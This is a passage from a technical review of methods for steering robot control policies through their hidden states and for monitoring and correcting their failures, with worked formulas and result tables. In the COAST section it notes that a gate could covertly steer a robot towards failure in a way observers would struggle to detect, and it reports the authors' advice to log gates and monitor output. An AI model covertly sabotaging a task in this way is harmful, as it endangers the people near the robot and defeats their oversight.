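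Rejection sampling, which draws several action chunks and executes one that satisfies the limit, succeeded in fewer than 10 per cent of rollouts for either limit, even when the number of chunks was increased from 5 to 100. With 100 chunks, inference took almost seven times as long as for the unmodified policy. The chunks differ only in their starting noise, so if the policy almost never lifts an object that high or that low, drawing more chunks will rarely produce a suitable motion.

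Action clipping, a much simpler method, also did well. It changes the commanded motion directly whenever that motion would violate the height limit. It needed no tuning for the upper limit, but it needed a margin of 4 centimetres for the lower one, because the arm can rise only a little in a single control step and so has to start rising early. Since the robot's own sensors measure height, an engineer who only wants to limit height has little reason to edit hidden states.

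The case for the controller is stronger when the requirement is hard to write as a limit on motion. In the next four tests, the robot had to grasp an object in a particular place or choose between two objects. The wine bottle test had 100 simulated rollouts per method, and the others 50 each on a real arm. The table gives the percentage of rollouts with the preferred behaviour.

| Preferred behaviour | Unmodified policy | Changed prompt | Value vectors | Probe-based controller |
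|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a wine bottle at the base, not the top | 28 | 40 | 3 | 73 |
| Grasp a mug of coffee by the handle, not the rim | 14 | 46 | 38 | 74 |
| Choose a banana for the blender, not a metal fork | 52 | 40 | 64 | 100 |
| Choose a glass bowl for the oven, not a plastic one | 48 | 62 | 94 | 100 |

The controller keeps the probe's output in the target range by construction, but this does not guarantee the intended grasp. In the mug test, the robot still took the mug by the rim in 13 of 50 rollouts, with one finger of the gripper in the coffee. The increase in handle grasps from 14 to 74 per cent is still large, especially since the researchers fitted the probes for the hardware tests on the 50 rollouts of the unmodified policy, and for the mug only seven of these contained a handle grasp.

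The robot chose the right object every time in both tests. With 50 independent rollouts, however, a robot that picked the wrong object 5.8 per cent of the time would still have a one-in-twenty chance of a perfect record. The robot also only had to pick up the right object and handle it successfully. Buurmeijer and colleagues did not test whether it could then use the blender or the oven. They state that the method does not guarantee safety, and suggest combining it with filters on the robot's motion that do provide guarantees.

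Value vectors gave inconsistent results. They nearly matched the controller on the bowls, where a difference of three rollouts could be chance, but cut the preferred bottle grasp from 28 to 3 per cent. An edit whose name suggests it should help can therefore make the behaviour worse, and only a test on the task in question will reveal this. The probe has an advantage here because its training labels describe the behaviour itself, but somebody has to provide those labels.

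### Steering with sparse features

A sparse autoencoder learns without labels to break a hidden state down into a few active features. A developer can steer with feature j by adding a multiple of its direction dⱼ to the hidden state h, giving h′ = h + s·dⱼ, where s sets the strength. But somebody still has to work out what the feature stands for.

Swann, McGranahan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models*, trained sparse autoencoders on OpenVLA and on eight layers of π0.5, four of them in the action expert. The large majority of the features corresponded to stretches of particular training demonstrations. These memorised features are active in a few similar episodes, often for a long time. A general feature, such as one for grasping, switches on briefly whenever the event occurs, in many different scenes. To separate the two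 kinds among thousands of features, Swann and colleagues computed statistics such as the share of episodes in which a feature is active and the number of times it switches on per episode. They labelled a sample by hand and fitted a logistic regression to classify the rest.

In LIBERO, steering with general features produced behaviour that matched the features' meaning, and the effect carried over to other tasks and scenes. Steering with memorised features is risky because activating one favours the action sequence of an old demonstration, so the robot may reach for the place where an object stood then. Fine-tuning on small datasets increased the share of memorised features, while training on the larger and more varied DROID data led to more general ones. A policy that a company has adapted to its own workshop with a few dozen demonstrations may therefore be harder to steer this way than the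 original.

Some quantities are also hard to represent with a single direction. For example, the gripper's position takes three numbers to describe, so an ordinary sparse autoencoder has to divide it among several features. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) tests block-sparse features instead, each of which is a group of directions, usually three, that switch on and off together. The researchers learned both kinds of feature from about 52 million hidden states in 45,344 episodes, without averaging over tokens.

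They then asked the robot to pick up one object and put it in a basket, while a fixed edit to the hidden state of the noun redirected the robot to another object. They used three pairs of objects and ran 20 trials for each combination of pair and kind of feature.

| Features | Average number edited | Went for the other object | Grasped it | Put it in the basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 2.5 | 88.3% | 83.3% | 75.0% |
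| Block-sparse | 2.3 | 100% | 96.7% | 93.3% |

Editing two or three features was thus enough to change the robot's target for an entire rollout. A user could get the same result by naming the other object in the instruction, so the edit adds no control over the robot, but it is evidence that these features determine the target in this policy.

Two other edits would be harder to replace with words. One changed the image tokens in a middle layer, which changed where the policy located each object. The other changed a single token in a late layer that carried the target's position. The researchers measured how much each edit changed the predicted motion, as a share of the change produced by copying in all the relevant hidden states from a run with the other target. At the late layer, one feature, whether ordinary or block-sparse, reproduced at least 98 per cent of that change. For the image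 tokens, the ordinary autoencoder reproduced 97.3 per cent using 36 features, while the block-sparse one reproduced 84.6 per cent using 20.

These two edits have not yet steered a moving robot. The researchers evaluated only the first predicted chunk of actions, because an edit to image tokens would have to follow the object as it moves across the camera's view. Doing this reliably would require a tracking system, which would bring back some of the engineering that steering was meant to avoid.

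### Gates fitted on success and failure

All the edits so far require someone to specify which behaviour to change. Miao, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Conceptor Activation Steering (COAST)*, need to know only which rollouts succeeded. They edit the action expert because they suspect the vision-language part already contains enough information about the task but the action expert fails to use it.

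Their method builds on conceptors, matrices that preserve the directions in which hidden states vary a lot and shrink the others. If R is the covariance matrix of the hidden states from successful rollouts, the conceptor is

C₊ = R(R + I/a²)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and a is a setting called the aperture. In a direction with variance λ, the conceptor multiplies the hidden state by λ/(λ + 1/a²). With a = 1, a variance of 9 gives a factor of 0.9, and a variance of 0.11 gives a factor of 0.1.

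A second conceptor, C₋, describes the failed rollouts in the same way. Miao and colleagues combine the two into a matrix that preserves what varies in successes but not in failures:

C = (C₊⁻¹ + (I − C₋)⁻¹ − I)⁻¹

For a direction in which the two conceptors have the factors c₊ and c₋, this becomes c = 1/(1/c₊ + 1/(1 − c₋) − 1). Suppose one direction varies strongly in successes and hardly at all in failures, so that c₊ = 0.9 and c₋ = 0.1. Then c = 0.82. If another direction varies strongly in both, with c₊ = c₋ = 0.9, then c = 0.10. While the robot is running, the policy continues with

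h′ = (1 − β)h + βCh

where β, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. With β = 0.5, the gate multiplies the first direction by 0.91 and the second by 0.55.

On the MetaWorld benchmark of tabletop tasks, only about 1 per cent of the dimensions of π0.5's action expert remained after this combination. The gate therefore shrinks nearly the whole hidden state by about the same factor, 1 − β. Since each layer of the action expert first normalises its input, much of this shrinkage should cancel out at the next layer, leaving the few preserved directions relatively stronger. The paper's main results do not include a control that shrinks every direction equally, which would show how much the choice of directions contributes.

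Miao and colleagues fit the gate for each task on 15 rollouts. They tried one gate for all denoising steps, a separate gate for each step, and a gate based on successes alone. The comparisons include supervised fine-tuning on the same 15 rollouts, an earlier method that steers with sparse-autoencoder features, and contrastive activation addition, which adds the difference between the average hidden states of successes and failures. RoboCasa is a set of simulated kitchen tasks, and Diffusion Policy is a robot policy without a vision-language model. The first column of numbers shows the success rate without steering, in per cent, and the others show the change from it in percentage points.

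| Policy and benchmark | Unsteered | Fine-tuning | Mean difference | Sparse features | Gate, successes only | One gate | Gate per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, LIBERO-10 | 43 | −3 | +4 | +17 | +20 | +33 | +37 |
| π0.5, MetaWorld (ten tasks) | 69 | −16 | +10 | +8 | +13 | +25 | +25 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 40 | −9 | +2 | +9 | +16 | +15 | +15 |
| GR00T N1.5, RoboCasa | 59 | −9 | +3 | +10 | +14 | +16 | +12 |
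| Diffusion Policy, RoboCasa | 32 | – | +4 | +10 | +7 | +13 | +14 |

The gains are large, but the biggest come from early fine-tuning checkpoints, which Miao and colleagues used on LIBERO and MetaWorld because fully trained models fail too rarely there to fit a gate. On RoboCasa, where GR00T N1.5 and Diffusion Policy were fully trained, a gate that used the failures gained 12 to 16 points. Miao and colleagues also conclude that subtracting the failures consistently beats using successes alone. Their table supports this for LIBERO and MetaWorld, but on RoboCasa the gate based on successes did slightly better for π0.5 and fell between the other two gates for GR00T.

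Miao and colleagues state that they tested on 30 new rollouts per task, but nearly all the rates for π0.5, steered or not, are multiples of 1/15, while the fine-tuning results include many odd multiples of 1/30. The steering results may therefore come from only 15 rollouts per task. A gain of 37 points across ten tasks would still be far too large to be due to chance, but the results for single tasks are imprecise.

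The other problem is with the claim that a gate fitted on one task can help with another. For the LIBERO task in which the robot puts soup and cream cheese in a basket, the paper reports a gain of 67 points with a gate from a different task. The unsteered success rate was 80 per cent, so the steered rate would be 147 per cent. Several other entries are impossible in the same way, unless the researchers measured them against a weaker version of the policy. The general idea that tasks with similar failures can share a gate may still be right.

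The method also worked on a real arm with a version of π0.5 trained on DROID. The success rate rose by an average of 40 percentage points across three tasks, with 15 trials each. A gate fitted using a single successful rollout brought the success rate for closing a microwave to 46 per cent.

Miao and colleagues point out that someone could fit the same kind of gate to steer a robot towards failure, and that an observer would struggle to recognise a steered policy from its actions. They recommend that operators log every gate they use and monitor the robot's output separately.

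### When pushing towards failure helps

In *RoboIRS*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested steering on a fully trained π0.5 under distribution shift. They used LIBERO-PRO, a version of LIBERO with new backgrounds and object positions, and selected 15 tasks on which the unsteered policy succeeded in roughly 10 to 85 per cent of rollouts. The method is therefore meant for a policy that can do the task but does it unreliably.

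For each task, they collected up to ten successful and ten failed rollouts and trained linear classifiers on the hidden states of the action expert, one for every layer and every action in the chunk. Each step of a failed rollout counts as a failure from the moment the gripper leaves the space that successful attempts passed through. In each layer, they steer the action token whose classifier has the highest AUROC on held-out rollouts, and only in the last denoising step. With w as the classifier's weight vector, the edit is

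r′ = r ± α · (‖r‖/‖w‖) · w

where r is the hidden state of the token. The scaling makes α the size of the edit relative to the hidden state, so α = 0.05 adds a vector 5 per cent as long as r. The table compares the methods over 150 rollouts per task.

| Method | Average success | Inference time |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered policy | 44.4% | 134 ms |
| Gradient of a success classifier applied to the action | 43.6% | 138 ms |
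| Best of 16 sampled chunks | 58.6% | 1,075 ms |
| Mean difference between successes and failures | 62.6% | 136 ms |
| Classifier weights (RoboIRS) | 66.2% | 136 ms |

Steering improved performance on 12 of the 15 tasks. Steering in a random direction had no effect (44.0 per cent success), so the improvement depends on the direction used. Steering also raised the success rate of Cosmos Policy, a model that also predicts video, from 35.4 to 55.4 per cent on eight tasks. On a real arm with an unfamiliar background, steering helped π0.5 remove a memory module from a motherboard in 22 of 50 attempts, up from 12, and pull out a USB connector in 16, up from 6.

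Sampling several chunks worked much better here than in the height tests, where even 100 draws hardly helped. The policy sometimes completed these 15 tasks, so a batch of 16 chunks had a reasonable chance of containing a good one. A classifier then had to pick it out, and the whole process took eight times as long as steering.

RoboIRS's advantage over the simple mean difference comes from one task, putting a carton of milk in a basket, where RoboIRS succeeded in 72.7 per cent of rollouts and the mean difference in 16.0 per cent. On the other 14 tasks, RoboIRS averaged 65.7 per cent and the mean difference 65.9 per cent. The choice of token seems to matter more than how the direction is computed. With a randomly chosen token in each layer, success was 57.3 per cent using the classifier weights and 56.5 per cent using the mean difference.

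The classifier outputs the probability of failure, so adding w moves the hidden state towards what it classifies as failure, and subtracting w moves the state away. Lei and colleagues chose the sign in the formula by trial. By the paper's definitions, they added w in 6 of the 15 simulated tasks and in both tasks on the real arm, even though one would expect subtraction to work. Some of the largest gains came from adding w. For example, success at putting alphabet soup in the basket after the objects had changed places rose from 39.3 to 90.0 per cent.

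Lei and colleagues suggest that w represents some factor that must be present in the right amount for the task to succeed. If success requires more of it than the policy usually produces, adding w helps, even if failed attempts have more still. They also acknowledge that a direction can predict the outcome without being useful for steering. Even an accurate failure probe, with an average AUROC of about 0.9 at the chosen tokens, therefore doesn't show which way to push the hidden state.

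Finding the right strength and sign for an edit takes many trials. In simulation, Lei and colleagues ran 20 rollouts at each of five strengths for every task, and repeated them with the opposite sign if the first sign made performance steadily worse. Including the rollouts for the classifiers, each task needs at least about 120 attempts before the steered policy is ready. In a workshop, each attempt needs a reset, and an edit with the wrong sign could break something.

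The result may also be specific to one kind of mistake. A vector fitted on scenes where the robot had to put a bowl on a plate against a new background also raised success from 62 to 86 per cent when the objects had changed places, because in both settings the robot mostly failed by grasping the bowl inaccurately. But the vector for the alphabet soup task came from scenes in which the robot confused the soup with butter. In another version of the task, where the robot confused the soup with salad dressing, the same vector lowered success to 46 per cent, compared with an average of 59.3 per cent without steering.

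## Using probe readings to stop or correct the robot

A controller can also act on the robot's motion directly and leave the hidden states unchanged. It can stop the arm, hand control to a person, discard the current action chunk and call the policy again, move the arm a short way before the policy resumes, or filter each commanded movement.

Stopping the robot requires only an alarm, but it can do harm. For example, if the robot freezes while pouring, the liquid keeps flowing. Calling the policy again is just as simple, but a deterministic policy will repeat its mistake if the scene hasn't changed. Moving the arm to a better position requires information about where objects are, which a failure score doesn't contain.

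### Object positions from layer 8

Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeAct*, built a controller for OpenVLA-OFT that uses a probe to locate objects. The probe reads the layer 8 hidden states of the camera image's tokens, which form a 16 × 16 grid. Averaging neighbouring states reduces the grid to 4 × 4, and principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, compresses the result to 1,024 numbers. An MLP with four hidden layers then outputs a position and a confidence value for each of several objects. The controller ignores any object with a confidence below 0.5.

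The MLP lists the objects in no fixed order, so during training the Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing of estimated and true positions with the smallest total error. While the robot is running, the same algorithm matches new estimates to the objects tracked so far, so that the controller doesn't confuse two mugs from one frame to the next.

Keeping the grid makes the estimates more accurate. At layer 8, the probe reached an R² of 0.968 on held-out frames with the grid, compared with 0.926 when Zhang and colleagues averaged all the image tokens into one vector. Deeper layers did slightly worse, and the R² with the grid was 0.934 at layer 28.

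The method is called training-free because it needs no new demonstrations and leaves the policy's weights unchanged. But its probe was fitted on 50,000 frames from the policy's own rollouts, with object positions supplied by the simulator. On a real robot, someone would have to measure these positions with markers or a separate camera system. If that equipment stayed in place, it could replace the probe by measuring the positions directly.

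Zhang and colleagues justify the design by comparing the probe's estimate of the target's position with the point where the gripper first closed, using 300 episodes in which they had rearranged the objects. In successful episodes, the estimate was 3.4 centimetres from the target on average, and the gripper closed 7.8 centimetres away. In failed episodes, the gripper closed 34.9 centimetres away, while the probe's error was 10.4 centimetres according to the table and 12.4 according to the text. They conclude that the policy still perceives the object correctly and goes wrong only in turning this information into motion. However, the probe's error at least triples in the failed episodes, where the controller depends on it, and 10 centimetres is enough to miss a mug.

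### From an empty grasp to a forbidden zone

A rule-based state machine tracks the attempt through phases such as approach, grasp and transport. When the gripper comes close to a tracked object, the controller records the height of both. It confirms a grasp if the fingers stop before they close completely and the gripper and object rise together. If the fingers close completely, or the gripper rises but the object does not move, the controller registers an empty grasp. If the fingers snap shut during transport, it registers a drop.

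After the first failure, the controller pushes the gripper back and lets the policy try again. If the policy fails a second time in the same area, the controller creates a spherical zone around the point of failure and uses a control barrier function to keep the gripper out. This function is positive where the gripper may be and negative where it may not:

h(x) = ‖x − c‖² − r²

Here x is the position of the gripper, c the point of failure and r the radius of the zone. The gradient ∇h = 2(x − c) points away from the centre of the zone. For a proposed movement u, the filter requires

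∇h · u ≥ −γh

To a first approximation, h can therefore shrink by at most a fraction γ in one step, so the gripper has to slow down as it approaches the zone. If the policy's movement satisfies the condition, the robot executes it unchanged. Otherwise, the filter adds the shortest correction that does:

u′ = u + [(−γh − ∇h · u)/‖∇h‖²] · ∇h

The probe-based controller of Buurmeijer and colleagues uses the same geometry, but it corrects a hidden state, whereas this method corrects a movement measured in metres.

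Suppose the gripper is 6 centimetres from the point of failure, so that x − c = (0.06, 0, 0), and the zone has a radius of 0.05 metres. With γ = 1 and a proposed movement of (−0.02, 0.01, 0), the calculation is:

- h = 0.0036 − 0.0025 = 0.0011, and ∇h = (0.12, 0, 0)
- ∇h · u = −0.0024, which is 0.0013 below the permitted −0.0011
- the correction is (0.0013/0.0144) · (0.12, 0, 0) = (0.0108, 0, 0)
- the filtered movement is (−0.0092, 0.01, 0)

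The sideways part of the movement stays the same, and the part towards the zone shrinks by about half. The gripper ends up 5.2 centimetres from the point of failure instead of 4.1, just outside the zone. The formula keeps the gripper out of the zone if it started outside, γ is at most 1 and the robot executes the movement exactly. Under these conditions, h after the movement equals h + ∇h · u′ + ‖u′‖², which can't be negative.

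The filter guarantees much less than the word "safety" suggests. The zone marks a place where the policy has failed, and doesn't account for obstacles such as a person's hand or a glass. The filter also limits only the gripper's position, so the arm's elbow can still hit something. Zhang and colleagues switch the filter off during grasping and transport. The policy still has to find the right position itself, because the filter only blocks the old one.

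### What ProbeAct gained

On LIBERO-plus, the controller raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 69.6 to 74.1 per cent. The largest gains came when the robot started in an unusual position (from 31.9 to 40.3 per cent) or the camera had moved (from 56.4 to 63.8 per cent). With new backgrounds or image noise, success rose by one percentage point or less. For a version of the policy already fine-tuned on LIBERO-plus scenes, the controller raised average success with unusual starting positions from 28.0 to 32.2 per cent.

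These results don't show how much the hidden states contribute. The paper compares layers and ways of pooling, but it doesn't test the controller without the filter, without the push backwards or without the probe. The gripper's own sensor can detect that the fingers have closed completely, which happens in drops and in one of the two kinds of empty grasp. A controller that simply backed off when this happened might achieve part of the gain. All the tests were in simulation.

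The paper also breaks down the results for 2,591 tasks from one part of the benchmark. The policy succeeded with and without the controller on 1,643 tasks, failed both times on 724, and succeeded only with the controller on 151. The paper doesn't mention the remaining 73, which by elimination must be tasks that the policy completed only without the controller. If so, the controller caused about one failure for every two it prevented.

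The missing tasks also affect the claim that the controller saves time. The paper gives an average of 275 steps per task without the controller and 255 with it, but these averages are correct only if the 73 missing tasks took no steps. If the policy alone needed its usual 114 steps for them and the attempts with the controller reached the 600-step limit, the averages would be about 278 and 272.

### Pausing, nudging and backing up

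Podolinsky and colleagues demonstrated another response to predicted failures with their probe, VLA-TuG. When the failure score crosses the threshold, the system pauses the policy, moves the arm slightly and resumes the policy. In a simulated example, the robot was about to put a bowl in the right compartment of a drainer instead of the left, but succeeded after a nudge to the left. On a real arm, the gripper missed a mushroom and hit the table without the intervention, but grasped the mushroom after the system moved the wrist camera towards it.

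These are demonstrations without a measured success rate. In simulation, the corrections came from hand-written rules for each type of failure. The paper acknowledges it did not evaluate this part of the system, although its abstract says steering improves task success. A single pair of rollouts can't establish this, because a policy that samples its actions may succeed on a second attempt without steering.

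Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, tested a response that needs no information about the scene. Their probe learns from rollout outcomes, as in *SAFE*. When it predicts failure, the controller pauses the policy, moves the arm back along its recent path, and lets the policy try again. The controller reverses the movements the arm made rather than those the policy commanded, because otherwise it might undo a movement that an obstacle had blocked. It also reverses the gripper commands, so backing up past a grasp opens the gripper. Backtracking does not restore objects that the robot has knocked over.

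On the ten long LIBERO tasks, the success rate rose from 61.0 to 68.4 per cent for SmolVLA, from 85.3 to 92.4 for π0-FAST and from 94.7 to 96.3 for π0.5. Landeg and Tambe used some of the same test runs to choose the controller's settings, and on the runs they had kept separate, π0.5 gained only 0.7 points. On the three shorter LIBERO suites, the change ranged from a loss of 0.4 points to a gain of 5.1. Landeg and Tambe have not tried the method on a real robot.

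The same alarm can raise or lower a robot's success rate, depending on how the robot responds. With a lower threshold, π0.5's success rate rose to 95.6 per cent when each retreat lasted 50 steps. When retreats could last up to 150 steps, it fell to 92.8 per cent, below the result without intervention. Landeg and Tambe suggest that long retreats used up too much of the time limit, but they did not test this.

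### Failures rescued and successes spoiled

An intervention raises the success rate only if it rescues more failures than it spoils successes. As before, π is the policy's failure rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate. If the intervention rescues a share q of the detected failures and spoils a share z of the falsely flagged successes, then

net gain = πdq − (1 − π)fz

The monitor from the earlier calculation detects 70 per cent of failures and wrongly flags 20 per cent of successes. If the policy fails in one rollout out of ten, the monitor raises an alarm in 70 failures and 180 successes per 1,000 rollouts. An intervention that prevents half of the detected failures adds 35 successes, so it lowers the overall success rate if it causes failure in more than 35 of the 180 falsely flagged rollouts, or about 19 per cent. The success rate rises from 90.0 to 91.7 per cent if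 the intervention causes 10 per cent of those rollouts to fail, but drops to 88.1 per cent if it causes 30 per cent to fail.

The limit depends heavily on how often the policy fails, as the table shows for the same monitor and the same rescue rate.

| Failures per 1,000 rollouts | Rescued | Falsely flagged successes | Share of these that can be spoiled before net harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 175 | 100 | all |
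| 100 | 35 | 180 | 19% |
| 20 | 7 | 196 | 4% |

Landeg and Tambe make the same point with their own figures. On one LIBERO suite, π0.5 succeeds 124 times for every failure, so an intervention that turned 1 per cent of successes into failures would do net harm even if it prevented every original failure.

The calculation gives a rescued failure and a spoiled success equal weight. This is reasonable if a failure and a spoiled success each waste one attempt, but not if the failure also breaks something. If one rescue counted as much as ten spoiled successes, the intervention in the example would do more good than harm even if it spoiled all 180.

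Few studies measure both effects, but Landeg and Tambe's results for π0-FAST on the long tasks imply that at least about 60 per cent of the unnecessary retreats did no harm. The controller triggered a retreat in 33.7 per cent of attempts, but the policy fails in only 14.7 per cent without it, so at least 19 per cent of attempts included an unnecessary retreat. Success rose by 7.1 points, so even if retreats rescued every failure, they spoiled at most 7.6 per cent of attempts, or about 40 per cent of that 19 per cent.

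In *Body and Soul*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) directly counted how many failures were rescued and how many successes were retained. Their monitor, GPT-6 Astra, judges progress from camera images, so the study tests interventions rather than probes. If the robot stalls or chooses the wrong object, GPT-6 Astra first rewords the instruction. If that doesn't help, it takes over the arm for a limited number of steps. The main test used 200 simulated kitchen scenes and the policy Xiaomi-Robotics-1. As a control, the researchers ran the same policy without GPT-6 Astra and repeated the original instruction every 160 steps.

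| Intervention | Failures rescued | Successes spoiled | Change in success rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervision by GPT-6 Astra | 37 of 85 | 11 of 115 | +13.0 |
| Repeating the instruction | 17 of 85 | 19 of 115 | −1.0 |
| Supervision by GPT-6 Astra, four other policies | 18 of 141 | 1 of 59 | +8.5 |
| ProbeAct, 2,591 tasks (spoiled successes by elimination) | 151 of 875 | 73 of 1,716 | +3.0 |

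Outcomes varied between runs even in the control, where repeating an unchanged instruction apparently rescued 17 attempts and spoiled 19. All 11 attempts that went from success to failure under supervision also failed in the control, so the supervisor may not have caused those failures. Of the 37 attempts rescued under supervision, 15 also succeeded in the control. The difference in overall success is therefore better evidence of the supervisor's effect than either the number rescued or the number spoiled alone.

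The supervisor took over the arm in nine of the 11 lost successes. In three of these, a corrective grasp missed and the takeover program then kept the gripper closed, which made a second attempt impossible. The supervisor was also slow. It called the language model an average of 71 times per episode, and waiting for the answers took 87 per cent of the total time. A fast probe could trigger calls to the slower model, but Shen and colleagues did not test this combination.

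Predicting a failure early doesn't guarantee that it can be prevented. Shen and colleagues cite work by Soddy and colleagues, who predicted the failures of a policy called MemoryVLA early but found that none of four interventions reliably made it succeed more often.

### Late alarms and costly resets

Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, compared responses from identical starting points. They saved the state of the simulator and the policy at the start of each action chunk, then returned to saved states and ran several continuations from each. In some the policy carried on, while in others the robot first followed a fixed script in which it paused, lowered and released whatever it was holding, and backed away. Small random disturbances made the repetitions differ. The experiment produced 128,340 continuations from 1,562 episodes.

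The researchers compared letting the policy carry on with running a recovery script. They counted a state as recoverable if their cautious estimate gave the chosen response at least an even chance of success in the remaining time. Of 66 failed OpenVLA-OFT attempts on LIBERO-plus, 14 contained a recoverable state if the policy carried on, and 33 did if the script ran. For π0.5, the number was 25 of 55 with either response. When the researchers weakened OpenVLA-OFT by adding strong noise to its actions, the script reduced the number from 51 to 41 of 87. A recovery movement therefore has to be tested with the policy and conditions it is meant for.

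Alarms often came too late for the robot to recover. For OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-plus, the median last recoverable state came at step 44 if the policy carried on and at step 64 if the script took over. A monitor that measures how long the gripper has hardly moved raised its alarm at step 133 on average. But lateness alone doesn't show that a monitor is bad. The chance to recover often ended so early that an alarm at a random time would also have come too late in about 73 per cent of the recoverable failures.

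Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also calculated whether it pays to stop and start again. They measured costs in resets, where one reset might mean that a person puts the objects back in place, and assumed that a typical successful attempt costs a tenth of a reset in robot time. OpenVLA-OFT failed in 13.7 per cent of attempts, and each failure ran for 220 steps, which cost 0.23 resets. An ideal detector that stopped every failure at the first step would therefore save 0.137 × 0.23 = 0.031 resets per attempt. A false alarm costs about 1.3 resets, one for the reset itself and 0.3 for completing the task afterwards. The savings cover the cost only if the false-positive rate is at most

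0.031/(0.863 × 1.3) ≈ 2.8 per cent

The false-positive limit for an ideal detector was 2.8 to 3.3 per cent with OpenVLA-OFT and 2.0 to 2.4 per cent with π0.5, depending on when the false alarms occur. Real monitors detect failures later and miss some, so their limits are lower. The monitor that measures how long the gripper has hardly moved had a limit of 1.0 per cent with OpenVLA-OFT, but its actual false-positive rate was 7.3 per cent.

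Hidden-state probes modelled on *SAFE* ranked failures well but did worse in this calculation of resets per completed task. One such probe, with its threshold set for a false-positive rate of 5 per cent, had a rate of 26.5 per cent on new tasks. Mahato and Ren (2026), in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, also found that a probe for OpenVLA lost accuracy when they switched from a blocked view to a shaking camera. Acting on the *SAFE*-style probe's alarms added about 0.5 resets per completed task to the roughly 0.3 needed without intervention. A timer that stopped every attempt at step 168 added only 0.004.

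The probes were more useful with the weakened policies, which fail more often. They reduced the penalty in three of six tests with these policies, by at most 0.043 resets. Using the script instead of a reset also made the penalty for the monitors' alarms much smaller. But for the two unweakened policies on LIBERO-plus, no monitor demonstrably reduced the penalty with either response.

These results cover only lost time, not accidents. Every failure in the data ended when time ran out, and the calculation assumes that failures cause no damage. If each failure also caused damage equivalent to one reset, and the ideal detector always prevented it, the same formula would allow a false-positive rate of 13.4 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT instead of 2.8 per cent.

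### Handing control to a person

If a false alarm hands control to a competent operator, the attempt should usually still succeed, but the operator loses some time. The system also has to decide when the policy can safely resume. *AutoIntervene* (Tang and Zhi, 2026) automates both the handover to the operator and the return to the policy on a two-armed robot. It compares the policy's image features and next planned actions with stored examples from successful attempts, without training a probe. If the planned actions repeatedly differ too much from those stored for similar situations, the operator takes over.

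The policy continues to compute actions while the operator works, and it regains control once several plans in a row match the stored examples. While the policy is in control, the system searches only nearby stages of the stored attempts, because similar images can require different movements at different stages. It searches all stages while the operator is in control, since the operator may have completed part of the task or gone back to an earlier stage. The decisions to hand control to the operator and to return it to the policy have separately calibrated thresholds.

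The operator controls the robot through a second pair of arms. To make the handover smooth, these arms move along with the robot while the policy is in control, so they are already in the right position when the operator takes over.

Tang and Zhi tested the system on nine real tasks and used the operator's corrections to retrain the policy. They report higher success after retraining, and less operator time, than when people decided when to step in. This is evidence that the system collects useful training data efficiently, but not that it prevents accidents. If an operator needs two seconds to react, the alarm must come at least two seconds before the robot would drop a glass, unless the robot can safely hold still in the meantime.

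## When the probe's training data differ from deployment

Every intervention so far depends on a probe fitted beforehand on other rollouts. If the robot then works under different conditions, its hidden states change, and the probe's estimates may change too, even when the quantity being estimated stays the same.

Suppose a new camera position moves every hidden state by the same vector Δ. Every estimate from a linear probe, ŷ = w·h + b, then changes by w·Δ, whatever the robot is doing. With the weights from the earlier steering example, w = (3, 4), a displacement of (0, 0.02) raises every height estimate by 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 metres. A displacement of (0.04, −0.03) is more than twice as long but doesn't change the estimates, because 3 × 0.04 − 4 × 0.03 = 0. The size of a shift in the hidden states therefore doesn't show how much accuracy the probe loses. Measuring that loss requires comparing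 the estimates with true values under the new conditions.

A shift can also change how a hidden state relates to the outcome. For example, a gripper that hardly moves for two seconds is a bad sign when the robot should be carrying a bowl, but normal when it is pouring. A probe fitted only on carrying would raise false alarms during pouring, and a constant correction would not fix this.

### Kinds of shift

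The most obvious shift is in the images, for example when the lighting changes or someone moves the camera. Zhu, Liu and Liu (*VLA-Scope*, 2026) ran OpenVLA on ten LIBERO-Spatial tasks with seven kinds of change: to the background, the camera, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the image noise, the layout of the objects and the robot's starting position. The policy still succeeded in 751 of 1,400 rollouts, so a monitor that treated every unfamiliar input as a failure would have been wrong more than half the time. The policy failed in 27.5 per cent of rollouts with a new layout and in 77.5 per cent with a new camera view.

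New tasks change the robot's movements as well as the images. Early detection is much worse on unseen tasks, and a monitor's score on familiar tasks can be a poor predictor of the drop. Podolinsky and colleagues compared nine detectors, including a simple one that measures whether a hidden state lies closer to those from failed or from successful training rollouts. When they held out whole skills, this detector had the best early-detection score on familiar tasks, 71.2, so a developer choosing by those results would have picked it. On the new skills it scored 15.9, below the 20 that a random score would get.

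Moving from simulation to a real robot changes many things at once, including camera noise, the friction between gripper and object, and the way failures end. A policy update changes the hidden states even if the scene and task stay the same.

Intervening causes another shift. Probes usually learn from rollouts without interventions. When a controller moves the arm off its usual path, the camera shows scenes that the policy would not have reached alone, and the probe's training data may contain no examples of them. Interventions that change the robot's behaviour more can take it further from that data.

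### An early-warning probe for OpenVLA

Mahato and Ren tested a probe on new images while keeping the tasks the same. They ran OpenVLA, fine-tuned on LIBERO-10, on five of the ten tasks, with 20 rollouts per task in each of four conditions. In the clean condition, the policy saw the normal camera images. In the other three, a program covered part of each image with a black rectangle, shifted the image to imitate a shaking camera, or changed its colours. The simulated scene stayed the same. The black rectangle reduced successes from 57 to 17 out of 100.

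At every step, they recorded one hidden state from the feed-forward part of layer 8, 10 or 16. They took it from the last pass OpenVLA makes to generate an action, when it has already produced all but one of the action's tokens. The probe could therefore use the action as well as the policy's view of the scene.

A set of rules assigned each failed rollout a failure time, which was the first moment when the robot grasped the wrong object, dropped what it was holding, or made almost no progress towards the target for 25 steps. If none of this happened, the failure time was the end of the rollout. Nobody checked these times by hand.

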